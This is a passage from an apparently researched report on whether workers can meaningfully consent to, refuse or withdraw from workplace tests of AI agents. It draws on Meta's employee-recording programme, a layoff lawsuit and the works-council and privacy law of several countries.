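Participants wanted explicit agreement on when an agent could replace the manager, but they disagreed about when it should. A vice president thought introductory sessions for new staff were repetitive and fully replaceable. A worker with one or two years' experience said newcomers need a real person most at that point. A junior programmer would have found an agent in her one-to-one meetings disrespectful, since those meetings were her chance to make an impression. A consent form that said only "the agent may handle routine meetings" would hide this disagreement, because the manager and the worker would interpret "routine" differently.

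Hu and colleagues recommend permanently labeling anything an agent sends and documenting when it is active, what data it was trained on and which logs the company keeps. One manager suggested displaying the agent's level of authority so that people would know whether they had to follow its instructions. An employer could include all of this in a consent request because these are design choices.

The agents in the study were imaginary, so it can't show how people react to a real one. Managers and workers attended the same workshops, so some workers may have held back, even though the researchers rotated the speaking order and encouraged workers to challenge the managers.

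### What employers must say, and what workers know

EU law will require employers to give some notice even where they need no consent. Under Article 26(7) of the AI Act, employers must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The EU has postponed this duty until 2 December 2027. It will cover pilots of high-risk agents already on the market, to which the consent rule for tests usually does not apply.

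The notice can be short. Article 26(7) requires employers to tell workers that they will be subject to a high-risk system, and refers to national rules on informing staff for the procedure. It doesn't list what workers must be told, as Article 61 does for people in a test, and it gives them no right to refuse. The article doesn't require notice for a drafting agent, which is not high-risk.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires digital platforms to tell workers about automated monitoring and decision systems that they use or are introducing. The disclosure includes what the systems monitor, why, who receives the data and which factors weigh most in decisions. Workers must receive it before any change that affects their working conditions. A courier in the EU may therefore be entitled to a fuller account of an agent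 under test than an insurer's claims handler is.

Surveys suggest that many employees start with little information. When Gallup asked US employees in the third quarter of 2025 whether their organisation had introduced AI, 23% did not know, and non-managers were less likely to know than managers. In a 2020 poll for the Trades Union Congress, the British union federation, fewer than a third of workers said their employer consulted them when it introduced new technology. Both surveys probably understate the problem, since workers who wrongly believe their employer uses no AI on them will answer with confidence.

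*Almost all workers want their employers to legally have to disclose AI* (Cawley, 2026) reports near-universal support among workers for a legal duty to disclose AI monitoring. Such a duty would help handlers at the insurer ask better questions before they signed, though some answers would still depend on how the test went.

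## Refusing, and withdrawing later

A handler who understands the insurer's test may still refuse to take part. Her refusal may change nothing, depending on what the insurer has set up for people who refuse.

### A right to refuse and a way to use it

A worker has a formal right to refuse if a law, a contract or her employer's promise says she may. She has a real option only if she can use that right without asking permission, can still do her job afterwards, and avoids what she refused. The Dutch company with the fingerprint clock did not meet the first condition, because workers who did not want to give a fingerprint reportedly had to see the director.

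The way an employer asks can also greatly change how many workers take part. Under an opt-in scheme, a worker takes part only if she does something, such as signing, while under an opt-out scheme she takes part unless she objects. Only opting in can count as consent under EU law, but employers elsewhere can often choose between the two. For *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. Of those who had to opt in, 42% agreed, while 82% of those who had to opt out stayed in. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79% of them agreed.

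The third group's answers suggest that most people who stayed in under the opt-out scheme were willing, and that requiring people to opt in left out many who were also willing. But the experiment had no boss in it, and at work a person who opts out has to take a step that others may notice and read something into. Requiring all 40 handlers to tick yes or no would avoid both problems, since neither answer would take more effort than the other.

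### Meta records its staff

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave its US employees no choice about being recorded to train AI agents. In April 2026 it told them that it was installing software on their work computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional images of their screens, a program it called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when an employee asked about opting out, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop". Meta left out its European staff because privacy law protects them from this kind of recording, so the newsletter suggested moving to Europe as the one way to refuse.

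Meta said that agents need real examples of how people use computers, including how they choose from a dropdown menu. Bosworth told staff that the project had completed a privacy review. The company promised to protect sensitive content and to keep the data out of performance reviews. However, the tool was allowed to record Gmail, and Bosworth advised anyone worried about that to avoid checking personal email at work.

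Meta told employees in an internal memo that they could improve its models "simply by doing their daily work". If the recordings are a by-product of work on company laptops, Meta can argue that it asked for nothing extra. Carolan (2026), in *Meta’s Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor*, objects that the data has enormous value to Meta apart from the work it describes. She calls it "captured capital", the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa's term for data taken from workers involuntarily or by coercion in order to automate jobs. Carolan also doubts that Meta's employees could have given real consent, because the company was announcing layoffs at the same time. In the week the recording became public, Meta confirmed that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce.

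An employer could also defend a ban on refusals on statistical grounds, because volunteers may differ from everyone else. The size of the problem is easy to work out. If a share r of the staff refuses, the average for the whole staff differs from the average among participants by

r × (refusers' average − participants' average).

Suppose the insurer's three refusers make eight errors per 100 letters and the other 37 make four. The participants' average is 0.3 errors too low (0.075 × 4), which the insurer can accept. If half the team refused, the average would be two errors too low, but the insurer would already have learned something more important about its agent from the refusals. The argument is even weaker for Meta, which wanted examples of people using menus and could have recorded volunteers.

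Reports soon emerged that Meta was collecting more than it had first stressed. According to the technology site TechSpot, internal documents seen by Reuters showed that MCI covered more than 200 apps and websites and captured the contents of emails and messages. Some employees concluded from their own analysis that it also logged code changes, browsing history and clipboard actions. A Meta spokesman called their claims "fundamentally inaccurate" but did not address the technical points.

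Employees handed out flyers at several US offices and started a petition. According to heise's *After protests*, some repeatedly ignored the software's requests for consent, and others disabled the software in their device settings. When employees can't opt out, their consent does little more than record that they saw the notice. PwC's consent forms in Greece had the same defect.

In June, Meta made some concessions. Employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes, after which it resumed automatically. They could also apply for an exemption if they handled sensitive content, feared running out of bandwidth at home or had limited access to power on the road. The company would record summaries of what people typed instead of their exact words, and only a few engineers would see the raw data. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* notes that the memo did not explain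 how Meta would decide requests for full exemption.

An employee could use the pause when she logged in to her bank or wrote to her doctor, but it did not let her decline to train the agents. The exemption might have let her decline, but only if the company accepted her reason. Under the EU's AI Act, a person taking part in a real-world test may leave without giving a reason.

The programme then stopped after a security failure made employees' recorded data readable across the company. Outlook Business reports that Meta discovered the flaw on 18 June and that its first repair failed. Meta suspended the recording on 22 June. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) lists private conversations, performance data and transcriptions among the exposed material. No worker could have judged this risk when Meta announced the safeguards in April, because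 it depended on how well the company would implement them.

By mid-September, more than 1,800 employees had signed the petition and the programme was still on hold, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta described the programme as suspended, not cancelled, and indicated that taking part would be optional if it came back. The company had not explained whether it had already trained models on the recordings. The protest won employees a pause button, and the leak led to the suspension. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether the protest or the leak persuaded it to make any return voluntary.

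### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

In July, 26 employees whom Meta had selected for layoff sued the company in a federal court in California. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) quotes their complaint, which lists "keystroke- and activity-monitoring data" among the tools that Meta allegedly used to score, rank and select people. According to Reuters reporter Daniel Wiessner, they also say that Meta's performance reviews depended partly on how far employees had adopted AI. The plaintiffs, who had taken medical or family leave or asked for disability adjustments, argue that the scores counted against them because Meta kept measuring while they were away.

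Meta denies wrongdoing and says that people made the decisions. It also says the claims lack merit (Mion, 2026, *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*).

If the allegation is true and the keystrokes came from MCI, Meta broke its promise to use the recordings only for training. The plaintiffs have not proved either point. Large employers often run other monitoring software, and some Meta staff described MCI as a layer within the company's existing monitoring tools.

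The court has not yet decided the merits. On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused to block the layoffs. According to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, he found "serious questions" about the merits but thought money could make up for most of the losses if the employees won later. He treated four plaintiffs on Meta-sponsored visas separately because they might have to leave the country within 60 days, and ordered Meta to explain how it had selected them. Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, reports that Orrick was more sceptical at a hearing on 24 August, where he said the evidence so far had not persuaded him that the plaintiffs would probably win. He thought their claims better suited to arbitration, a private procedure that most workers at large US companies agree to when hired, and noted that they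 could ask for an independent audit there.

The Standard quotes Orrick on the plaintiffs' main difficulty, that "they were not in the rooms where it happened". A worker who accepted recording because her employer promised to use the recordings only for training would face the same difficulty if she later suspected that the employer had broken that promise.

The lawsuit also shows how a worker who refuses could lose her job without any manager deciding to punish her. If an employer scores people on recorded activity, someone who refuses recording leaves the same gap as someone on maternity leave. Unless a person checks why the gap is there, both look unproductive.

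### Compulsory AI use and xAI's recordings

Other employers have made it risky to refuse AI, mostly when introducing finished tools. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said in August 2025 that he had given engineers about a week to start using AI coding tools. He then held a Saturday meeting with those who had not, and fired the ones without a good reason. In April 2025, Shopify's chief executive told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation and would count in performance reviews.

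These employers can reasonably rate people on how well they use company tools, just as they can expect them to answer email. The rating becomes a problem when the company also runs a test of such a tool and calls it voluntary. If the insurer rated handlers on how often they used the agent, a handler who declined its drafts would score zero even if her own letters were the best on the team. In EU terms, she would suffer a detriment for refusing, so the consent of the handlers who signed would not be free. The insurer can avoid this by rating handlers on settled claims and errors, however they produced their letters.

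Business Insider reported in July 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had asked more than 200 employees to film 15- to 30-minute conversations with a colleague so that its chatbot could learn to interpret facial expressions. Some staff declined. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that the company had then described providing such data as a job requirement for its AI tutors, the employees who write and correct training material. The release it asked them to sign granted a perpetual licence to use their faces and voices.

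An AI tutor's job is to supply training data, so xAI could argue that a recorded conversation is the same work in another form. But a tutor still has an interest in how her face is used after she leaves, which she may not have in an answer she corrected. Under a perpetual licence, the company could still be using her likeness ten years after she resigned, and she would have no way to stop it.

### Refusals that nobody can carry out

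Sometimes an employer accepts a refusal and still collects the data. Meta did not install MCI on computers in Europe, but it acknowledged in an internal document quoted by TechSpot that the tool would capture chats and emails between US employees and people abroad. Meta notified its non-US staff of this. A colleague in Dublin could avoid being recorded only by not writing to anyone in the United States, which few jobs would allow. Kleanthi Sardeli of noyb, the privacy group behind the Outlier complaints, argued that employees had written those messages to do their jobs and that feeding them to an AI model was incompatible with that purpose. Meta has told the Irish data protection authority that collecting EU employees' data is not the tool's main aim.

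The same thing happens when one person in a meeting switches on an AI note-taker, or when someone hands over old files. RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work* mentions reports that OpenAI, through a partner company, asked contractors to upload real documents from their past and current jobs. A contractor can refuse, but the colleagues who helped make a spreadsheet years ago will probably never hear about the request.

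In Europe, a worker can at least check whether her refusal was respected by making a subject access request, which obliges her employer to disclose what data it holds on her and why. If her messages appear in a log she had refused to be included in, she has evidence for a complaint.

The three handlers at the insurer who do not want to take part can easily refuse the drafts by writing their own letters. Refusing the log is harder. If one of them goes on holiday and a random colleague takes over her files, the chance that this colleague is in the log is 37 in 39, or about 95%. When the colleague corrects the agent's next letter on one of those files, the log may record the absent handler's notes along with the correction. To prevent this, the insurer would have to strip earlier notes from each entry.

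Assigning cases fairly is harder still. Suppose the team receives 1,000 claims a week, of which 200 are difficult. Each handler's fair share is 25 claims, five of them difficult. If the agent gives easy claims to the people who use its drafts, because it writes good letters for those claims, the three refusers still get 75 claims between them, but all 75 could be difficult. That is five times their fair share of difficult claims. Their work would slow down and their ratings would probably fall, although nobody meant to punish them.

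The insurer could prevent this by drawing 75 claims at random each week and putting them in a separate inbox before the agent reads the main one. On average, 15 of them would be difficult, or five for each of the three handlers who refused. A person would assign the claims, which would take an hour and a quarter a week at a minute each. The separate inbox would also keep the agent from reading the refusers' correspondence. The insurer would learn how a few handlers fare without the agent, though the comparison would be rough because the three were not picked at random.

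The insurer must also keep the old way of working available. If it deletes the letter templates in week four because hardly anyone uses them, the three handlers still have the right to refuse the agent but can no longer do their jobs without it. This is a common way for a pilot to become permanent, and it can happen without a decision by anyone senior.

### Leaving after the data has been used

A handler who joins the log in the first week and withdraws in the seventh can expect the insurer to stop recording her. But how hard it is to remove the data she has already contributed depends on what the developers did with it.

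Developers mostly improve the agents described earlier by rewriting their instructions and adding test cases. A developer can delete a test case taken from one handler's correction if each case carries a code linking it to her. Removing her contribution to an instruction is harder. If several corrections, including hers, led the developers to tell the agent to check the date of the storm before drafting a letter, her contribution is part of a general rule that contains nothing about her. Data protection law probably does not entitle her to have it removed, though she may still dislike having helped.

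If a developer has trained a model on her data, as Meta intended to do with its recordings, her contribution is hard to remove. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers slightly in response to each example, so no part of the model holds one person's contribution. The surest remedy is to train the model again without her data, which takes a lot of computation. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that takes less. Developers divide the data into separate portions, train a small model on each, and have the models vote on each answer. To remove one example, they retrain only the model trained on it. With 20 equal portions, that takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining.

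The saving disappears if a handler's corrections are spread over all 20 portions, because the developers then have to retrain all of them. To prepare for withdrawals, they would have to keep each person's data together from the start. The method also lowers quality, since each small model learns from less data, and developers do not usually build large language models this way.

Regulators can order a more drastic remedy. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition, and required it to delete the resulting models as well as the pictures. The settlement shows that a remedy can still be possible after a model has been trained on someone's data, but the commission was protecting consumers, and an employee could not count on similar help.

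In a 12-week test, delaying the use of corrections would do more good than any technique for removing data. If the insurer held each correction for two weeks before the developers could use it, a handler who changed her mind could take back any correction less than two weeks old. The insurer should also tell her when she signs that older contributions may be permanent. The delay would set back the agent's improvement by two weeks, which is a real loss in a short pilot. If a test is too brief to allow the delay, the insurer should probably collect corrections without names.

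### Who the law protects when they refuse

Workers have no general legal right to refuse AI at work. In most countries they must follow lawful and reasonable instructions, and most US employers can dismiss people for almost any reason the law does not forbid. Workers who refuse therefore need a specific protection.

Sometimes the instruction itself is unlawful. A Queensland sawmill dismissed Jeremy Lee in 2018 because he would not use its fingerprint scanner. The appeal bench of Australia's employment tribunal ruled in 2019, in *Lee v Superior Wood*, that the dismissal was unfair. The company had not given the notice that privacy law requires, so Lee did not have to obey. The bench added that any consent he gave after being told he might lose his job would not have been genuine.

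Discrimination law can protect workers who refuse because of their religion or a disability. Beverly Butcher, a coal miner in West Virginia, refused a hand scanner for religious reasons. His employer, Consol Energy, had let two workers with injured hands enter a number on a keypad instead, but refused him the same option. He retired and complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work. The agency sued Consol on his behalf, and in 2017 an appeals court upheld an award of more than $586,000. He probably won because the keypad showed that the company could easily have accommodated him. A miner who simply disliked being scanned would have had no such claim, and neither would a handler who distrusts the agent, but a handler whose disability makes the agent hard to use might.

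US safety rules also protect an employee who refuses a task that she reasonably believes could kill or seriously injure her, if she has asked the employer to fix the danger where possible and has no time to call an inspector. EU and British law protect workers who leave their post because of serious and imminent danger. These rules could help a warehouse worker whose employer tests a new agent that steers the robots around her, but they would not help someone who handles insurance claims.

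US law protects workers more when they protest together. The National Labor Relations Act covers employees who act jointly for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court applied it to seven machinists whose employer had fired them for walking out of a freezing workshop. The petition and flyers at Meta look like protected protest, though the act does not cover any signatories who were supervisors or managers.

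The act is less helpful to people who want to keep working without the AI. Employees may stop work altogether, but an employer can usually discipline those who stay at work, draw their pay and refuse part of the job. If the insurer were American, the three handlers could safely sign a petition against the agent. They could also walk out, although employers may permanently replace workers who strike over working conditions. Their position would be weakest if they carried on settling claims without the agent, which is what they want to do. They could argue that they were refusing a method and not the work, but that argument is doubtful. A handler who objected alone and only on her own behalf would not be protected. Some unions have won contract clauses that let their members refuse AI tools.

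In the US, New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring but do not let staff decline it. California civil rights rules in force since October 2025 bar employers from using automated systems that discriminate, and require them to keep the systems' data for four years. Those records could help plaintiffs who were not present when the decisions were made.

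California's privacy rules come closest to a right to refuse. From 1 January 2027, large businesses that use automated technology in place of human judgment for significant decisions must notify the people affected and generally let them opt out. These decisions include hiring, pay, dismissal and the assignment of work. State law also forbids retaliation against employees who use their privacy rights. The rules do not apply if a person with authority to change the result actually reviews it. They also exempt software that assigns work if it is effective for the employer's purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

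An insurer in California would have trouble using this exemption during a test, since the purpose of the test is to find out whether the agent works. It could use another exception to the opt-out by offering handlers an appeal to someone able to overturn the agent's assignments. Otherwise it would have to let the three handlers opt out and have a person assign their claims.

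## Approval by works councils and other elected representatives

A single handler who objects to the insurer's agent can do little about the shared inbox, but a body that represents all 40 handlers can ask for a second inbox, lower targets during the test and a fixed end date. In some countries the insurer is not allowed to start the test until that body agrees. The insurer may then want to treat the agreement as its workers' consent.

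### Whether a council can say yes for a worker

Researchers who want to study pupils or prisoners often need permission from the head teacher or prison governor first. Ethicists call this gatekeeper permission. It lets the researcher into the school or prison, but under the main international guidelines for health research, published by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, it does not replace each participant's own consent.

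A works council has a better claim to speak for workers, because they elect it. But a claims handler has much less control over her council than a client has over a lawyer she authorises to accept a settlement for her. The client chose the lawyer, told him what he could accept and can dismiss him at any time. Germany holds its regular works council elections every four years, most recently in spring 2026, so a handler hired that June will normally have to wait until 2030 to vote. If the insurer's site has 900 employees, its council has 13 members. At least seven must take part in a vote, and a majority of those present decides. Four people, none of whom need ever have handled a claim, could therefore approve the test.

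A works agreement can oblige the three objectors to put up with the agent, but it does not show that they are willing. Defenders of collective consent can reply that laws also bind citizens who voted against them, but few people would say that a citizen who opposed a tax consented to it by paying.

Councils also bargain, and a bargain can benefit people other than those who make the concessions. If the council accepted the log of corrections in return for two years without redundancies, most of the 900 employees might welcome the agreement, including some of the 40 handlers whose corrections the insurer records. It would still be strange to call the agreement the handlers' consent, since the other 860 employees it protects give up nothing.

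Bargaining can still protect workers in ways that 40 individual signatures can't. A single handler can't stop her colleagues from sharing their error counts, which makes her look suspicious if she keeps hers private. A council can keep the log out of everyone's appraisals, so that nobody has a reason to join just to look good. It can also raise an objection without naming the person who made it, which would have helped the participant in the wellbeing-app study who feared being singled out for having concerns.

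### Being told, being asked and having to agree

An employer informs representatives by giving them the facts early enough to prepare a response. It consults them by also exchanging views with them before it decides. A 2002 EU directive requires both when a decision is likely to change the organisation of work substantially. It covers companies with at least 50 employees or sites with at least 20, depending on which threshold a country chose. After consulting, the employer may still do what it had planned.

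Co-determination is a stronger right, under which the employer may not act until the council agrees or an arbitration body decides. It is the only one of these rights that lets a council stop a test by refusing, though an arbitrator can overrule the council's refusal, unlike a patient's refusal of surgery.

### Germany's veto over monitoring

Under Germany's *Works Constitution Act* (2001), employees may elect a council at any site with at least five permanent staff. While an employer is still planning a test of AI agents, it must inform the council about the new way of working, including any use of AI, and discuss the effects on staff. The council may call in an expert at the employer's expense, and since a 2021 reform it no longer has to prove that it needs one to assess AI.

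The insurer then needs the council's agreement if the agent is a technical device "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021) explains that the Federal Labour Court asks only whether a device is suitable for monitoring, so the rule can apply even if the insurer bought the agent to draft letters. In 2018 the court applied the rule to an Excel sheet that recorded attendance. A log with a handler's name beside every correction is clearly suitable for monitoring too.

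If the two sides cannot agree, either may go to a conciliation committee, which has an equal number of members from each side and a neutral chair. The committee's award takes the place of an agreement. An agreement or award applies directly to the employees it covers, including the three objectors. Courts enforce the procedure even when the employer's purpose is good. The International Organisation of Employers reports a German ruling on a company that used camera images to check that its staff kept their distance during the pandemic. The court found that the company had violated its works council's co-determination rights, and that sending the images abroad for anonymisation breached a works agreement.

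The law firm Luther, which has employers as clients, complains that some works councils obstruct software just to exercise their rights. The complaint has some merit. Nearly every office program records who did what, so the councils' right over monitoring now covers most office software.

In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court ruled that an employer did not need new approval from the group's works council to let employees use ChatGPT. The employer had unblocked the site and published guidelines for its use. Employees could choose whether to use it, through the browser and with their own accounts. The works council asked the court to make the employer block the site again and withdraw the guidelines, but the court refused. It found that the employer was not monitoring employees through ChatGPT, because it could not see any records OpenAI might keep of what they typed. The guidelines concerned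 how people did their work, which an employer may decide alone, and a group agreement already covered the browser.

The ruling is a sensible reading of the monitoring rule, but it has the awkward effect that an employer can avoid the council's veto by telling its staff to use private accounts. Each employee then accepts the AI company's terms on her own. The insurer could not avoid the veto this way, because its agent works in the insurer's own inbox and the insurer keeps the log.

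Some monitoring is unlawful even when every step of the approval procedure has been followed. In 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court struck down a conciliation award that let an insurance company collect continuous statistics on individual claims staff to find out how evenly work was spread. The judges held that such complete and permanent recording intruded too far on the employees' right of personality, which protects privacy and self-determination. A 12-week log limited to corrections is less intrusive, but it would come closer to what the court prohibited if it also covered every minute between corrections.

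### A software test and its provisional agreement

The leading European case on collective approval of a test concerns Workday, a cloud program for personnel records. In 2017 a corporate group introduced it in all its companies, including one in Germany that already used other personnel software and had works agreements about it. On 3 July 2017 the German company and its works council signed a provisional agreement for the test phase.

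*MK v K GmbH* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) describes a provisional agreement between a company and its works council on testing Workday. During the test, the company could not use the software for personnel management, such as appraising staff. It could load only the data listed in an annex: names, personnel numbers, starting dates, places of work, the company's name, and phone and email details. The two sides kept extending the agreement until a final one replaced it on 23 January 2019, after more than 18 months.

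The company sent its parent's server in the United States more data than the annex allowed. According to the employee who sued, who chaired the company's works council, the extra data included his private contact details, pay, tax and national insurance numbers, nationality and marital status. He argued that the test had needed no real data, because invented records would have shown whether the program worked, and that the company had in any case gone beyond the agreement.

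The lower courts dismissed his claim, according to the law firm FGvW. The Federal Labour Court then referred several questions to the EU court, which answered two of them. German law allows employers to process staff data on the basis of collective agreements, so the German court asked whether such an agreement must also meet the GDPR's general rules, especially the requirement that processing be necessary. It also asked whether courts should largely defer to the employer and the works council, who know the workplace, on what is necessary.

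On 19 December 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that works agreements must meet the general rules of the GDPR, and that judges must review them in full and disregard any clause that does not comply. The GDPR lets countries and the parties to collective agreements adopt more specific rules to protect employees, but they may not use these rules to get round the rest of the regulation. The Court accepted that employers and works councils are usually well placed to know what a workplace needs, but it ruled out compromises that weaken the protection of staff for economic or practical reasons.

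Under this ruling, the council may still agree to the log in exchange for job security, but the insurer must show that it needs each handler's name in the log. A promise of no redundancies does not help to show this.

The case then returned to Germany. The employee had asked for €3,000, according to heise online's *Too much data in the cloud*. On 8 May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded him €200 plus interest (Bundesarbeitsgericht, *8 AZR 209/21*) and ordered him to pay fourteen fifteenths of the costs of both appeals. Fiedler explains in *Germany* that the damage was his loss of control over data that had unlawfully gone to another company in the group. At that rate, an insurer that did the same to all 40 handlers would owe them €8,000 in total if they all sued.

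The employee had dropped his argument about the data that the annex did allow. The court therefore did not decide whether a company that keeps to its provisional agreement may load real staff data when invented data would do. An answer would have helped companies that plan tests the most. Bird & Bird's *Germany* asks whether the judges missed the chance for a landmark ruling.

Two weeks before the EU judgment, the higher labour court of Hesse held that data protection is not itself subject to co-determination, which narrows what a German works council can insist on. CMS's *EuGH*, a law firm's commentary, adds that a works agreement cannot make unlawful processing lawful. The insurer's council can still refuse a log that lets managers monitor handlers, and can demand that the log not be used in appraisals. Its position is weaker if it demands a shorter storage period purely on data protection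 grounds, although the insurer may agree to one voluntarily.

### Dutch and Austrian councils

Dutch businesses with at least 50 staff must have a works council, and the insurer would have to approach its council twice. It must ask for the council's advice before it introduces an important new technology. If the insurer rejects the advice, it normally has to wait a month before going ahead, and during that month the council can appeal to a specialised chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. The judges decide whether the employer could reasonably have reached its decision.

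The insurer must also obtain the council's consent to rules on handling staff data and on systems suited to observing attendance, behaviour or performance. The log needs consent for both reasons. If the council refuses, the insurer can ask a judge for permission. The judge grants it if the refusal was unreasonable or weighty business reasons require the measure. If the insurer goes ahead without consent or permission, the council can declare the decision void in writing within a month of learning of it.

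Austria comes closest to giving a council a true power of consent. According to Eurofound's *Austria* (2023), an employer needs the works council's consent before using control systems that affect human dignity, and using them without a works agreement is unlawful. No arbitration board can overrule a council's refusal. In a workplace without a council, the individual employee's consent is enough, and the employee can withdraw it at any time unless they have agreed in writing to a fixed period. This fallback seems backwards, because individual consent is least convincing where workers have no council to refuse on their behalf.

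### French courts on when a test begins

French companies with at least 11 employees must hold elections for a social and economic committee. In companies with at least 50, the employer must consult the committee before introducing new technology or ways of monitoring staff. The committee normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it calls in an expert, and silence counts as a negative opinion. The employer may proceed whatever the opinion, so the committee's main power is to make the employer explain itself and wait.

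Employers can try to shorten the wait by calling the first weeks of use a pilot. A company near Paris did this while it was consulting its committee about several new applications, some of which used AI, and the committee took it to court. The company called the pilot an experiment, but an interim judge in Nanterre found that the staff concerned were already using the tools, at least in part, and held that the pilot was therefore a first introduction. On 14 February 2025 the judge ordered the company to suspend the tools until the consultation had ended, with a penalty for each breach, and awarded the committee €5,000.

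The judge left room for a trial that an employer needs to present a sufficiently developed plan. The insurer might be able to let two volunteers run the agent on copies of settled claims before consulting anyone. A twelve-week trial with 40 handlers on live claims would be much harder to describe as preparation. In July 2025, an interim judge in Créteil also suspended AI tools at an employer that had not consulted its committee. These are first-instance orders that other courts need not follow.

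In 2018 France's highest court ruled on an assistant based on IBM's Watson that helped staff at the bank Crédit Mutuel deal with large volumes of customer email. The health and safety committee wanted an expert's report on it. The court held that the bank did not have to accept one, because the program had only minor effects on working conditions and made the work easier. An insurer could make the same argument about an agent that drafts letters, but would have more trouble making it about one that also assigns the work and records each handler's corrections.

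### Italy and the worthlessness of forty signatures

In Italy, Article 4 of the Workers' Statute of 1970 covers any equipment that can be used to monitor workers remotely. An employer may install it only for organisational or production needs, safety at work or the protection of company property. It must first reach an agreement with the company's union representatives, some of whom are elected by the whole workforce. Unlike in Austria, if there are no representatives, or they refuse, the employer can apply to the labour inspectorate for authorisation.

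Employers have tried to rely on individual consent instead of the procedure. In 2012 Italy's highest court cleared an employer whose entire staff had agreed in writing to cameras, but in 2017 it held that workers' consent is no defence to the criminal offence of skipping the procedure. The court reasoned that an employer could otherwise have every new recruit sign a declaration accepting any monitoring at all, and the recruit would suspect that the job depended on it. The procedure also protects a collective interest, which individual workers cannot sign away. Even if all 40 handlers in Milan signed willingly, the insurer would still need approval from the union representatives or the inspectorate.

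Italian law requires no agreement for tools that workers use to do their jobs, so the insurer would argue that a drafting agent is a work tool like a word processor. In 2017 Italy's labour inspectorate decided that call-centre software that brings up a customer's record when a call comes in is a work tool, but software that records how long each operator spends on calls and breaks is not. By analogy, the agent's drafting would need no agreement, but a log that identifies each handler probably would.

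### Where collective approval fails

In a dispute over pay, the Federal Labour Court ruled in 2022 that a works agreement has no effect if the council's chair signed it without a valid vote of the council. The employer cannot rely on the chair's apparent authority. The council can still approve the agreement afterwards, and the employer may ask for the part of the minutes that records the vote. An insurer that did not ask for the minutes could find in week ten that it had no agreement for its log.

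Many workers have no council. In Germany, fewer than half of private-sector employees work at a site that has one, because employees must organise the election themselves. Freelancers such as Outlier's AI trainers usually have no site where they could hold an election. The EU's Platform Work Directive partly addresses this by giving platform workers' representatives rights to information and consultation on automated systems. Platforms with more than 250 workers in a country must also pay for an expert to assist the representatives. To use these rights, platform workers who have never met must first find a representative.

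Procedures designed for a single large purchase are also poorly suited to agents. An agent that its supplier updates every week will change eight times during a two-month French consultation. German law sets no deadline for agreement on monitoring, and a conciliation committee can add months. Agreeing at the start on a list of the changes that matter would save some of that time, as it would with repeated requests for individual consent.

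### The UK's undecided proposal

British workers have no general equivalent of a works council with a veto. Some have a recognised union that can bargain for them. Others can use regulations from 2004, under which a request from 2% of the workforce obliges the employer to set up arrangements for information and consultation. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation that ran from 8 July to 30 September, acknowledges that these rules do not generally reach the routine adoption of workplace technology. It concerns digital tools that collect information about workers or make decisions based on it, including AI, and it asks whether the government should adopt any of three measures:

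- Option A is a statutory code of practice with guidance. Breaking the code would not be unlawful in itself, but employment tribunals could take it into account.
- Option B is a legal duty to consult and negotiate with unions or elected representatives, with a view to agreement. Employers could still proceed without agreement.
- Option C is guidance without legal force.

The government expressed no settled preference and kept open the possibility of doing nothing.

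Under option A, a handler would first have to win a claim, such as unfair dismissal. The tribunal could then raise her compensation by up to 25% if the insurer had unreasonably ignored the code, so an award of £10,000 could become £12,500. A handler who still had her job and whose only complaint was the log would gain nothing directly. Option B would make the insurer talk to representatives before the test. Under the strongest version in the questionnaire, employers could not proceed in specified high-risk cases without agreement, which would come close to co-determination.

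Option B is particularly difficult to apply to tests. The UK government notes that employers often introduce monitoring through pilots and updates, so it may be unclear when a duty to consult begins. Its examples of good engagement also include an employer that pilots a monitoring system with a group of workers and uses their feedback before the wider rollout. In the Nanterre case, however, the employer had to suspend a pilot until consultation was over. A British employer could follow both approaches by consulting the pilot group before the pilot starts.

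Unions want more than guidance. The TUC's *Make Work Pay*, a reply to the consultation of the same title, calls on the government to keep its earlier promise of negotiation "with a view to agreement". It cites a 2020 survey by the union Prospect, in which more than 70% of 7,500 members had no confidence in how their employers involved them in decisions on technology. People who answer a union's survey may be more critical than other workers, but the result gives little support to voluntary consultation. The communications workers' union (CWU, 2026) gave examples from postal, telecoms and financial services and argued that monitoring also costs employers money through stress, sickness and staff turnover.

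Hodge (2026) reported on 3 December, in *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools*, that the country was still considering what to do.

### What councils change in practice

The best recent figures on how works councils deal with AI come from *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (2026), a study from Berlin's publicly funded Weizenbaum Institute. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack surveyed managers at 440 German companies in 2025 and interviewed works council members at 233 of them. All the companies had a works council and at least 50 employees, and the sample favoured larger firms and industries likely to use AI. The findings therefore describe workplaces where collective approval has a good chance of working.

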